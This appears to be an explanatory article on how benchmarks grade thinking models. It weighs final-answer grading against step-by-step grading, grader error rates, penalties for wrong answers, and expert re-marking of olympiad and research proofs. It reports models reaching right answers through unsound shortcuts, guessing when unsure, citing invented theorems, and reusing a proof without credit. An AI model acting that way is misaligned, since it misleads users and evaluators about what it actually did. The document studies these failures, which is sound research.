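# Final-answer grading and the evaluation of thinking models: reasoning process, multiple valid solutions and the cost of effort

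## How thinking models are tested and what is in dispute

A benchmark is a standardized test for an AI model, made up of a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the model's work. Most benchmarks use outcome grading, which scores only the end product, such as a final number, a program that passes its tests or a database in the right state. Process grading scores the steps that led there. The choice between them has become contentious with the spread of thinking models (also called reasoning models), which are language models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. Critics of outcome grading hold that it hides how a model reached its result and rejects correct work that the answer key doesn't cover. Many also doubt that benchmarks fairly compare models that reason at different lengths.

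Benchmarks have changed the course of AI research at least twice. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that state-of-the-art AI could not beat simple statistical methods on a 1987 speech-transcription test, and that this helped bring on a 25-year slump in interest and funding. In 2012, a neural network's win on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, set off the deep learning boom. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, whom the magazine interviewed, considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but repairable.

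A thinking model writes a reasoning trace before it states an answer. In the trace, it may split the problem into steps, try an approach, check the result and start again. Some models keep this text in a separate channel. Others print it in the visible reply, and the provider bills it as ordinary output. Output is counted in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical question answering, reproduces a short reply with a visible trace, in which the model goes through numbered steps before it chooses a lettered answer. Reasoning effort is the general name for how much a model thinks or acts before it finishes, whether measured in tokens, time, money or actions.

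Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the answer. Many tests also give the model tools to search files, run programs or change records. In those tests, faithfulness includes whether the model's claims and actions are based on what the tools returned. The harness is the software around the model during a test, which sets its tools, memory, limits and prompts. The trajectory is the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results.

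### Four ways of grading

The simplest grading method compares the model's answer with a reference answer, which the benchmark treats as correct. If every answer is a whole number, a program can do this by comparing digits.

For programming tasks, the grader runs tests on the code. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives the model a reported bug from a public Python project. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking tests that already passed.

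When a model acts on a system, the grader can inspect the system's final state. Anthropic's example is an agent (a model that uses tools over many turns) that books flights. The agent's final message may state that the flight is booked, but the grader checks the database for a reservation.

Reports, essays and other open-ended work often have no answer key or test to check them against. They are usually graded by an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge often uses a rubric, a list of criteria that may carry different weights. Anthropic describes code-based graders as fast, cheap and objective, but brittle when a valid answer departs from the expected pattern. LLM judges handle free-form work better, but they cost more, can give different grades to the same output, and need calibration against human experts.

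All four methods are in use in late 2026. Artificial Analysis, which tests and ranks models, combines nine evaluations in version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index:

| Evaluation | Size | What the grader checks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 questions | Answer against a reference answer | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 questions | Answer against a reference answer | 10% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 physics problems | Number, formula or function, on an official grading server | 10% |
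| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 tasks | Test suite; every test must pass | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 tasks | Test suite; every test must pass | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 tasks | Final state of simulated business apps | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 tasks | Tests, plus a rubric with an LLM judge | 15% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 tasks | Rubric and side-by-side comparison by LLM judges | 15% |
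| GDP.pdf | 100 tasks | Rubric with an LLM judge; every criterion must pass for the headline score | 5% |

Reference answers are thus used to grade 35% of the index and test suites another 25%, not counting FrontierCode, which mixes methods. The methods overlap, since a language model also matches the free-text answers in HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience to the reference answers. None of the nine evaluations gives marks for the reasoning trace. FrontierCode comes closest to grading the process, because a scanner checks the trajectory and an attempt that looked up the solution scores zero.

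### One equation, three solutions

Suppose three models all answer 3 to the question "Find the positive solution of x² + 2x − 15 = 0", and the reference answer is also 3.

One model derives the answer by factoring the left side as (x + 5)(x − 3). A product is zero only when one of its factors is zero, so the model gets x = −5 or x = 3 and keeps the positive value.

Another tries values of x until one fits. The left side is −12 at x = 1, −7 at x = 2 and 0 at x = 3, so it stops there.

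The remaining model makes two mistakes. It factors the left side as (x − 5)(x + 3), which multiplies out to x² − 2x − 15, so the middle term has the wrong sign. It then reads the solutions off the brackets as −5 and 3, although these brackets would give 5 and −3. The two errors cancel, but either alone would have produced the answer 5.

Outcome grading cannot distinguish the three models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines outcome and process rewards for training, and the definitions also apply to testing. The outcome reward is 1 if a verifier accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. The process reward is the sum r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, with one term for each of the T steps. All three models get an outcome score of 1, but a competent step-by-step grader would reject the faulty derivation at its first line.

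Trial and error is harder to judge. Each substitution is correct arithmetic, and the last one proves that 3 solves the equation, so a grader who checks only whether the steps are valid should pass the solution. But the model hasn't shown that it can factor, which matters if the question was written to test factoring. Ren and colleagues call this solution hacking, which means reaching the right answer by a shortcut that replaces the step the question was meant to test.

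A false positive is wrong work that a grader marks right. The faulty derivation is one, at least if the test is meant to measure reasoning. A false negative is right work that a grader marks wrong. For example, a grader that matches answers digit by digit would produce one if a model wrote 3.0 instead of 3.

### From training to testing

The distinction between process and outcome began as a question about how to train models. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school problems. A model trained on final answers got 23.5% of answers wrong, and one trained on worked solutions got 22.3% wrong. Among the correct answers, however, human raters found bad steps in 19.8% of the first model's solutions and 11.4% of the second's, though the raters often disagreed with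 one another. One outcome-trained model correctly computed that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but its solution included the sentence "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day". *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, used harder problems and about 800,000 human labels on single steps. The study trained reward models, which score candidate solutions so that the best one can be picked. On recent science and mathematics exams, the reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the one trained on outcomes. Both studies were about what to reward in training, and Lightman and colleagues still judged their reward models by final answers. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied the distinction to testing. It scored each step for validity and redundancy,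 and found that higher accuracy on hard problems did not guarantee better steps. Developers then trained models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with rewards for final outcomes, and the models did so well on mathematics benchmarks that some observers thought the debate was over. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reopened it by having people read the solutions. A benchmark that checks only final answers could not have settled the debate, because it measures what the training rewarded.

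### Three separate claims

The dispute mixes three independent claims that need different evidence. The first is that bad reasoning can go unnoticed when the answer is right, the second is that grading against a single answer key marks good work wrong, and the third is that tests reward or penalise effort inconsistently.

Correct final answers can hide bad reasoning. Guo and colleagues report that two thinking models answered 80.1% of 146 competition problems correctly, but expert readers found the reasoning sound in only 39.7%. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that 50 to 69% of correct answers from three small models had flawed reasoning. That range depends on a cut-off, since a solution counted as flawed if its reasoning score fell below 0.8, and the model with the worst figure may have written longer solutions with more room for error. Such rates also do not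 necessarily apply to stronger models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) finds that the gap between correct answers and correct reasoning shrinks for the largest and best models.

Another complaint is that answer keys make the opposite error and reject correct answers. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where the grader rejected "96.12" because the key had 96.124991…. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other faults and loosened the harness, but because these changes were made together, the effect of the key alone is unknown. The same model failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. In physics, low scores had suggested that models were still weak. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) reports that an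 audit by Yale physicists concluded that the evaluations were broken and that the best models had come close to the ceiling of the leading benchmarks. Coding tests also sometimes reject programs that work.

Effort raises a different problem because two models can be given the same questions but different allowances. The medical benchmark suite *Medmarks* (2026) ran leading commercial models at their default settings, which meant medium reasoning for GPT-5.1 and 5.2, high reasoning for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and no thinking for Sonnet 4.5. It also capped output at 32,000 tokens, which MiroThinker 1.5 30B hit in 13% of its evaluations. Artificial Analysis lets thinking models write as much as their developers allow and stops other models at 16,384 tokens. Its caps on agents range from 50 turns on AutomationBench to 1,000 steps on Terminal-Bench-Science. Below the cap, effort does not affect the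 score, so a model that solves a Terminal-Bench task in 10 steps gets the same credit as one that needs 400. Artificial Analysis (2026) has published new per-task metrics alongside the scores since version 4.1 of its index, from June.

Models can also overthink, meaning that they produce reasoning that adds nothing to the answer or makes it worse. Most of the models that *Medmarks* examined wrote more on the questions they got wrong, but this alone is weak evidence of overthinking, because a hard question can cause both the long trace and the wrong answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) tests for overthinking more directly by making a model commit to an answer at successive points in its trace. This shows where the model still had a correct answer and what it wrote afterwards that led it to a wrong one. If models do reason their way out of correct answers, a token cap could raise some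 scores while lowering others.

Fixing one problem can make another worse. A grader that compares each step with a reference solution would catch the cancelling errors in the quadratic, but it might also fail a student who completed the square. Xia and colleagues argue more generally that many valid routes lead to the same answer, so no single written solution is a reliable standard for judging the steps.

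### The case for grading results

A person who asks for a working program wants it to work and rarely cares in what order the model opened the files. Outcome grading directly measures whether the program works. It also requires less labelling work. In the experiments of Uesato and colleagues, supervision by final answers took one to four tokens of labelling per question, while worked solutions took hundreds. Lightman and colleagues could check final answers by machine but had to employ people to label steps. Results also leave little room for disagreement. Two mathematicians may differ over whether a step needed more justification, but either can confirm that 3 solves an equation by substituting it.

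Those who build agents add that designers are bad at predicting good ways to do a task. Anthropic found that checks for a fixed sequence of tool calls penalized valid approaches nobody had anticipated, and advises that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex tasks. Uesato and colleagues also cautioned that written reasoning does not necessarily represent what happens inside the network, so a process grader may be scoring text that had little to do with the answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that process scores are also easier to game if their designers specify them badly.

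On this view, most of the complaints are reasons to improve outcome tests. A numerical tolerance handles "96.12". To rule out guessing, a test author can change the equation to x² + 2x − 14 = 0, whose positive solution, √15 − 1 or about 2.87, can't be found by searching through whole numbers. This is a strong reply when the author can foresee the shortcut and make the answer hard to reach by luck.

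Final-answer grading is weaker where the end product leaves out something that matters. Uesato and colleagues recommended outcome feedback for cases with a "reliable and complete" measure of success, and completeness is the harder of the two to achieve. In teaching, students need the steps as well as the answer. Anthropic's sample test for a customer-service agent checks that the refund went through, but also requires a call to the tool that verifies the customer's identity. An agent that skipped the identity check could leave the same refund in the database.

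## What a pass mark can show in theory

Every grader makes some mistakes, and a little arithmetic shows what they do to a score. Let p be the share of a model's work that is correct. The false negative rate is the share of correct work that the grader rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong work that it accepts. The model earns marks for the correct work that the grader recognizes and for the wrong work that slips through:

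observed score = p × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − p) × (false positive rate)

In a hypothetical example, a grader fails 20% of correct work (false negatives) and passes 5% of wrong work (false positives). A model whose work is 60% correct scores 50%, with 48 points from correct work (0.6 × 0.8) and 2 points from wrong work (0.4 × 0.05). A perfect model scores 80%. If several leading models stalled just below 80%, an observer might conclude that the last fifth of the questions was too hard for them, when the cause was the grader's false negatives.

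*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to LLM judges. A judge's errors inflate low scores, because a weak model gives more wrong answers that can be accepted, and deflate high scores, because a strong model gives more correct answers that can be rejected. The two effects cancel when p equals the false positive rate divided by the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. This value is 20% in the invented example and 75% for a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones.

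Anyone who knows both error rates can reverse the formula to get the true score from the observed one. Subtracting the false positive rate from the observed score and dividing by one minus the sum of the rates gives (0.50 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 60%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect tests such as medical screening. Learning the rates is the hard part, since people have to re-mark a sample of the answers. For the 30% and 10% judge and an observed score of 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that a confidence interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 re-marked answers, even with an unlimited number of test questions.

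### When grading errors change the ranking

Many readers care more about which model is better than about the exact scores. If the grader has the same error rates for both models, the observed gap between them is the true gap multiplied by (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate). With rates of 20% and 5%, a true lead of 10 points shrinks to 7.5. The better model still scores higher as long as the two rates sum to less than one. If they sum to exactly one, every model gets the same score, and if they sum to more than one, the ranking reverses.

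Programming tests offer some support for this. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark on the efficiency of code, notes that when researchers added stricter tests to HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, models' scores fell by as much as 28.9%. But their ranking barely changed, and the few models that swapped places had been nearly tied.

The guarantee disappears when the grader treats the models differently. Suppose one model solves 70% of the problems, often by unusual but valid methods, and the grader rejects 30% of its correct solutions. A more conventional model solves 65% and loses only 10% of its correct solutions. With no false positives, the results are:

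| Model | Truly correct | Correct work rejected | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual methods | 70% | 30% | 49% |
| Conventional methods | 65% | 10% | 58.5% |

The grader turns the first model's true lead of 5 points into a deficit of 9.5. A much smaller difference in treatment would still reverse the ranking, since the grader only has to reject more than about 16.4% of the first model's correct work. Checking the grader's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it marks 86% of the solutions correctly if both models attempt the same number of problems.

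In practice, graders reject correct answers from some models more often than from others. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested programs that compare mathematical answers by fixed rules. The programs almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected more correct ones as the models got stronger. Two models trained to reason at length had about 8% of their correct answers rejected, a much higher share than weaker models. An 8% loss can reverse only a small lead. It would lower a score of 70% to 64.4%, so even a rival with no correct answers rejected could overtake the model only if it was already within 5.6 points.

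*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) measured the same kind of distortion between prompts instead of between models. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, then received follow-up prompts, and an automatic scorer checked their replies for unsupported claims. In a balanced sample of 288 replies, the scorer agreed with a reference rater, itself a language model, 92.4% of the time, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. Those rates come from small groups, and a statistical test could not rule out that they were equal. A separate comparison on 300 matched cases is stronger evidence. A prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims over a neutral prompt by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by only 2.3 points according to the reference rater, a rise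 that could have been chance. None of the comparisons on matched cases changed direction when the reference rater replaced the scorer.

A reversal did occur in image recognition, where the answer keys contained mistakes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) corrected the wrong labels, then removed correctly labelled images to raise the share of corrected ones in the test. When that share rose from 2.9% to about 9%, the small network ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50. Larger networks can learn the labellers' systematic mistakes from the training data, and repeating those mistakes earns marks under an uncorrected key.

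### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

A scoring rule also affects whether a model scores better by guessing or by abstaining. Suppose a model has a probability q of answering a question correctly. Under right-or-wrong marking, an answer earns q points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model should answer whenever q is above zero to maximise its expected score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove this for any grader that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. They argue that this helps explain why models still hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods, since developers tune and select models by such scores.

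For example, suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions and have a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the rest correctly. If one model abstains on the rest, it scores 60. If the other guesses, it averages a score of 64 and gives 36 wrong answers. On a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guessing works like a false positive rate of 25%, so a model that can reliably answer 60% of the questions scores 70% on average.

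The final version of the paper, published in *Nature* under the new title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini therefore ranked higher on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models were run with instructions that abstaining earned nothing, GPT-5-mini guessed far more often and answered 21.8% correctly, against 20.2% for o4-mini. The original ranking had depended on how often each model guessed when unsure.

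The proposed remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points, an answer with probability q of being right earns q − (1 − q)L on average, which is positive only when q exceeds L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the examiner sets L = t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for the 75% threshold.) A penalty of a third of a point exactly cancels the average gain from blind guessing among four options. No finite penalty stops all guessing, but a user will often want an answer from a model that is 95% sure.

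Human exams, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, and that the benchmarks developers already compete on should adopt it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at best.

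They also tested whether the change would reward a more careful model. Four thinking models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the precaution. With a stated penalty of 1 point, it raised every model's score, from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini.

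### Replies to the penalty proposal

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state how confident a model must be before it answers. A test that states that threshold therefore measures behavior under instructions that models seldom get in everyday use. They also accept that sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstaining is crude, since a hedged answer such as "probably 1912" fits none of the categories well.

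Penalties for wrong answers also combine two abilities in one score, knowing the answer and knowing whether one knows it. Without the consistency check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. The negative scores show overconfidence, but they are a poor guide to how much the models knew. Publishing the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers would separate the two abilities and let readers apply whatever penalty suits their use.

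A more serious difficulty comes from the grader's errors. If the grader rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, a model that is certain of its answer has only an 80% chance of getting the mark. With a penalty of 3 points, answering then raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above about 94%, instead of the intended 75%. With a penalty of 9 points, the model should never answer. Heavy penalties therefore need a very reliable answer key, and they would most disadvantage a model with unusual but valid solutions.

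The right penalty also depends on how much harm a mistake does. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit. A failed program may do very little harm if the user's own tests will catch it, and for such work right-or-wrong marking may be close to what the user wants.

### Construct validity

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* proposes asking which property of a benchmark survives criticism: the ordering of the models, the level of their scores or the construct. A construct is a quantity that nobody can measure directly, such as reasoning ability, and construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about it. Even a perfect grader can't guarantee construct validity. It would rightly give a mark to the model that solved the quadratic by trial and error, but that mark would be misleading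 on a test of factoring.

Bean, Hafner and colleagues give an everyday example in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*. LinkedIn congratulates players who finish its puzzle games quickly on being smarter than 95% of CEOs. The timing may be accurate, but speed at sudoku is a poor measure of intelligence.

Construct validity comes from psychology, where Cronbach and Meehl set it out in 1955 for tests of things like personality. One way to check it is to compare scores across tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if several mathematics benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should rise and fall together (convergent validity). The pattern should also distinguish mathematical reasoning from other abilities (discriminant validity). This check can mislead if every benchmark in the comparison grades only final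 answers, because a model that is good at shortcuts can do well on all of them. The scores will then agree because of the shortcuts, not because the benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning.

Complaints about construct validity in AI are older than thinking models. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argued that no finite set of tasks could stand for "general" language or visual understanding, though they did not deny that benchmarks were useful. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that with training on web data, evaluators no longer know which models have already seen material similar to the test, and that unequal exposure can distort rankings.

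Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how benchmark designers deal with construct validity. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, from 2018 to 2024 for three conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened them down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks and scoring it used, and what its designers concluded from the results.

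Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring. Almost half of those definitions (47.8%) were contested, so about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Exact matching against an answer key contributed to the score in 81.3% of the benchmarks and was the only method in 40.7%. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Just over half (53.4%) gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

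These figures describe what designers reported, and a benchmark with no written justification may still be a good one. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K, a set of word problems, to be generally valid for grade-school mathematics, and became more doubtful only when people used it to make claims about logical reasoning. On 46 papers that were reviewed twice, agreement between reviewers averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and it stops in 2024, when thinking models were only beginning to appear.

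According to the review's discussion of memorization, for many abilities how a model reaches an answer matters as much as whether the answer is correct. A model that has seen a question in training can answer it correctly without doing any of the reasoning the question was written to test.

### Predicting output and inferring ability

A company that wants to automate invoice processing might test a model on 1,000 invoices drawn at random from its own files. If the model processes 95% of them correctly, the company can expect it to get about 95% of future invoices right. This prediction holds however the model did the work, as long as the grading is accurate, the future invoices resemble the sample and the model stays the same.

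Reading a score as evidence of an ability, such as "can do algebra", is different, because the ability is supposed to carry over to problems that were not on the test. Whether it does depends on the method. If the model whose two sign errors cancelled out in the quadratic made both errors every time, it would solve every equation of that type correctly, and its score would predict its future answers very well. But given the factored equation (x − 5)(x + 3) = 0, it would read the solutions off the brackets as −5 and 3, which are both wrong, and its perfect score would not have shown this weakness.

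In the expert marking by Guo and colleagues, 80.1% of answers were correct but only 39.7% were soundly reasoned. On more problems of the same kind, 80.1% remains the best forecast. If sound reasoning always carries over to a different kind of problem but flawed reasoning works half the time, the forecast drops to about 60%. If flawed reasoning never carries over, it drops to 39.7%. An evaluator can't tell from final answers alone which of these forecasts to use.

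Bad reasoning can also matter to someone who only wants useful output, if their tasks come to differ from those the test covered. But a flaw in the written reasoning doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, since the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

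## When experts re-mark answers that were counted as right

Several research teams have had people read the working behind correct answers to find out how often the reasoning is bad. They began with olympiad mathematics, where a problem can require a long argument and still have a number or formula as its answer, which a program can check.

### Olympiad answers with unsound working

Guo and colleagues built the MathOlympiadEval dataset from 204 competition problems, of which 146 require an answer and 58 require a proof. The problems come from the preliminary round of China's national olympiad, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and OpenMathReasoning, a large collection that draws on an online forum. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two thinking models from early 2025, wrote the solutions. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience then read these alongside the official solutions,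 and a different annotator did each of the three rounds of review. They accepted the reasoning only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps.

The two headline figures, 80.1% for correct answers and 39.7% for sound reasoning, are both shares of all 146 answer problems. It is easy to misread the 39.7% as a share of the correct answers. That share is 49.6%, or 58 of 117:

| Source | Answer problems | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound reasoning |
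|---|---|---|---|
| China, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 (53.8%) |
| IMO | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 52 | 30 (57.7%) |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 (49.6%) |

The IMO row has only 13 correct answers, all with unsound reasoning. If half of the models' correct IMO answers really had sound reasoning, all 13 would be unsound in about one of every 8,000 such samples. The paper seems to have reversed one of the other figures. In its introduction, 57.7% is the share of sampled OpenMathReasoning solutions that contain flaws, but in its results it is the share of correct answers from that source with *sound* reasoning.

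The annotators failed a whole solution if it contained a single error, such as a guess, a circular argument, a mishandled inequality or a miscalculation. In the 49.6% figure, a lucky guess and a good argument with one bad line therefore count equally as failures.

Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *Brains vs. Bytes*, found an even wider gap on harder problems. Seven evaluators, who were former olympiad medallists or had research training in fields such as mathematics, marked five models' solutions to 455 problems from the IMO shortlists of 2009 to 2023. No model solved more than 3.8% of them correctly. On the problems with a definite final answer, DeepSeek-R1 gave the right one 63.2% of the time, but none of those solutions was fully correct. OpenAI's o3-mini got 48.3% of the answers right, and 14.3% of those solutions were fully correct. These percentages are probably based on very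 few solutions, since the figures for another OpenAI model, o1, are 30.8% and 12.5%, which would fit 8 correct answers out of 26 problems and one fully correct solution.

The paper gives an example of how a model can get full marks from an answer key without solving the problem. The task is to find *all* functions f for which f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y). The model tries f(x) = kx, finds that it works and stops. The answer is correct, but the model has done nothing to rule out other functions. Mahdavi and colleagues also found many solutions that relied on invented theorems, and suspected that training on final answers had encouraged this.

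Two other studies report large drops when models have to justify their answers. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) introduced IneqMath, a set of olympiad inequalities rewritten so that each has a checkable answer. Accuracy fell by up to 65.5% when LLM judges also examined the steps, and o1 scored below 10%. These figures include the judges' own mistakes. *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks* asked 21 models to justify every option on multiple-choice tests and recorded drops of 10 to 45 points. Part of that drop reflects a harder task, because explaining why three options are wrong takes more work than picking the right one.

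*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven thinking models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which asks for proofs. Each model tried every problem four times, and two expert graders independently marked each solution out of 7. The best model, an updated DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Seven of the eleven scored below 5%. Leading models of that time were matching top students on the AIME, a qualifying contest that checks only numerical answers. But the USAMO is also harder, so the difference in marking doesn't explain the whole gap.

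The graders noticed habits that could come from training on final answers. Models often extended a pattern from a few small cases, which can be enough to guess a number but doesn't prove the answer. They also called crucial steps trivial. QwQ-32B once correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfied the condition, then put only the number 2 in the box that models learn to use for a final answer. A program that read only the box would have missed the better result in the text.

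### Proof-marked tests in 2026

These scores are now out of date. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO. A jury of language models graded the solutions, and people then reviewed all of them. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, July 2026) reports the first perfect score by an AI model at the IMO, where contestants must write full proofs. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each earned 35 of 42 points a year earlier.

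Experts have since moved on to marking research mathematics. The mathematicians who run the First Proof project collect problems that their colleagues have solved but not yet published. In spring 2026, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues tested four systems on ten problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Thirty specialists refereed 39 anonymized solutions, with two or three referees for each. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. In doubtful cases, the referees had to decide whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error without checking the correction themselves.

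Seven of the ten problems had a passing answer from at least one system. Four of the ten ask a yes-or-no question, so a grader that checked only the final answer would mark random guesses right about half the time. The referees could also give credit for unexpected methods. One system solved a problem about random processes with a method that differed from the human proof and impressed them.

They also found that the solutions often gave great detail on routine steps and little on the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. Two of them did not cite his paper, although they reused its labels. The referees still passed the solutions because the rules ranked correct mathematics above citations. Even a careful reader of a proof may therefore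 learn little about whether the system came up with the idea itself.

Expert marking also left some doubt about the totals. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the best system, ProofCouncil, six or seven passes and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro four or five, because some solutions were close to the boundary for minor revisions. ProofCouncil's own paper, *ProofCouncil* (2026), reports six passes for ProofCouncil and four for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. First Proof's later comparison implies seven and five.

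That comparison came with the third batch in October, when First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil had solved nine of ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra seven. Together, the systems solved all ten. The other weaknesses persisted, since only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. The referees now gave negative marks for wrong proofs and zero for problems left blank. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that Anthropic's entry, Siege, submitted only five solutions, of which three passed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the two batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the marking rules changed.

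The best systems can thus write sound proofs when a task requires them. In August 2026, a study from the Chinese company Alibaba examined whether they also reason soundly when a benchmark requires only an answer.

### How Ren and colleagues define a shortcut

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) count a solution with the correct answer as solution hacking only if it replaces an essential step with a shortcut that experts would not accept as a legitimate way of using the ability the question tests. Experts may accept several methods for the same question.

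To apply this, an annotator asks three questions. Does the shortcut replace a step the problem was meant to test? Does it avoid the ability in question, or just use that ability in a different way? And does the reasoning establish the answer independently, or only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

The same technique can therefore be acceptable in one solution and a hack in another. In one of the paper's chemistry examples, a model identifying a metal salt first derives an equation linking the masses of the salt's two parts. It then tries iron, checks every condition and uses the equation to rule out other candidates, so the solution counts as clean. In another example, a model recalls thallium sulfate and checks that its metal content matches the stated 81%. This solution is a hack because the model never calculates the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate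 (77%).

Ren and colleagues sort the shortcuts into five types and a remainder. The table shows how often each occurred among the solutions that their automatic detector flagged:

| Shortcut | What the solution does | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical search | Closes in on a value by repeated calculation instead of deriving it | 9.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Enumeration | Tries candidates, often stopping at the first that fits | 7.2% | 0.7% | 4.3% |
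| Pattern guessing | Extends a pattern from a few cases without proof | 8.4% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Formula guessing | Assumes or recalls a formula, then fits or checks it | 44.0% | 65.5% | 18.8% |
| Answer guessing | Proposes an answer and checks that it fits the conditions | 24.7% | 11.5% | 60.1% |
| Other | Drops a condition to get an easier problem, for example | 6.7% | 18.7% | 14.5% |

In a typical case of formula guessing in physics, the problem was about deriving the shape of a hanging elastic rope. The model got stuck on the forces, recalled that the shape is a parabola and added a two-line justification. Its answer was correct, but it had not derived the shape. The shares in the table are rough, because when an early version of the detector and an expert both flagged a solution, they named the same type of shortcut in 47.8% of cases.

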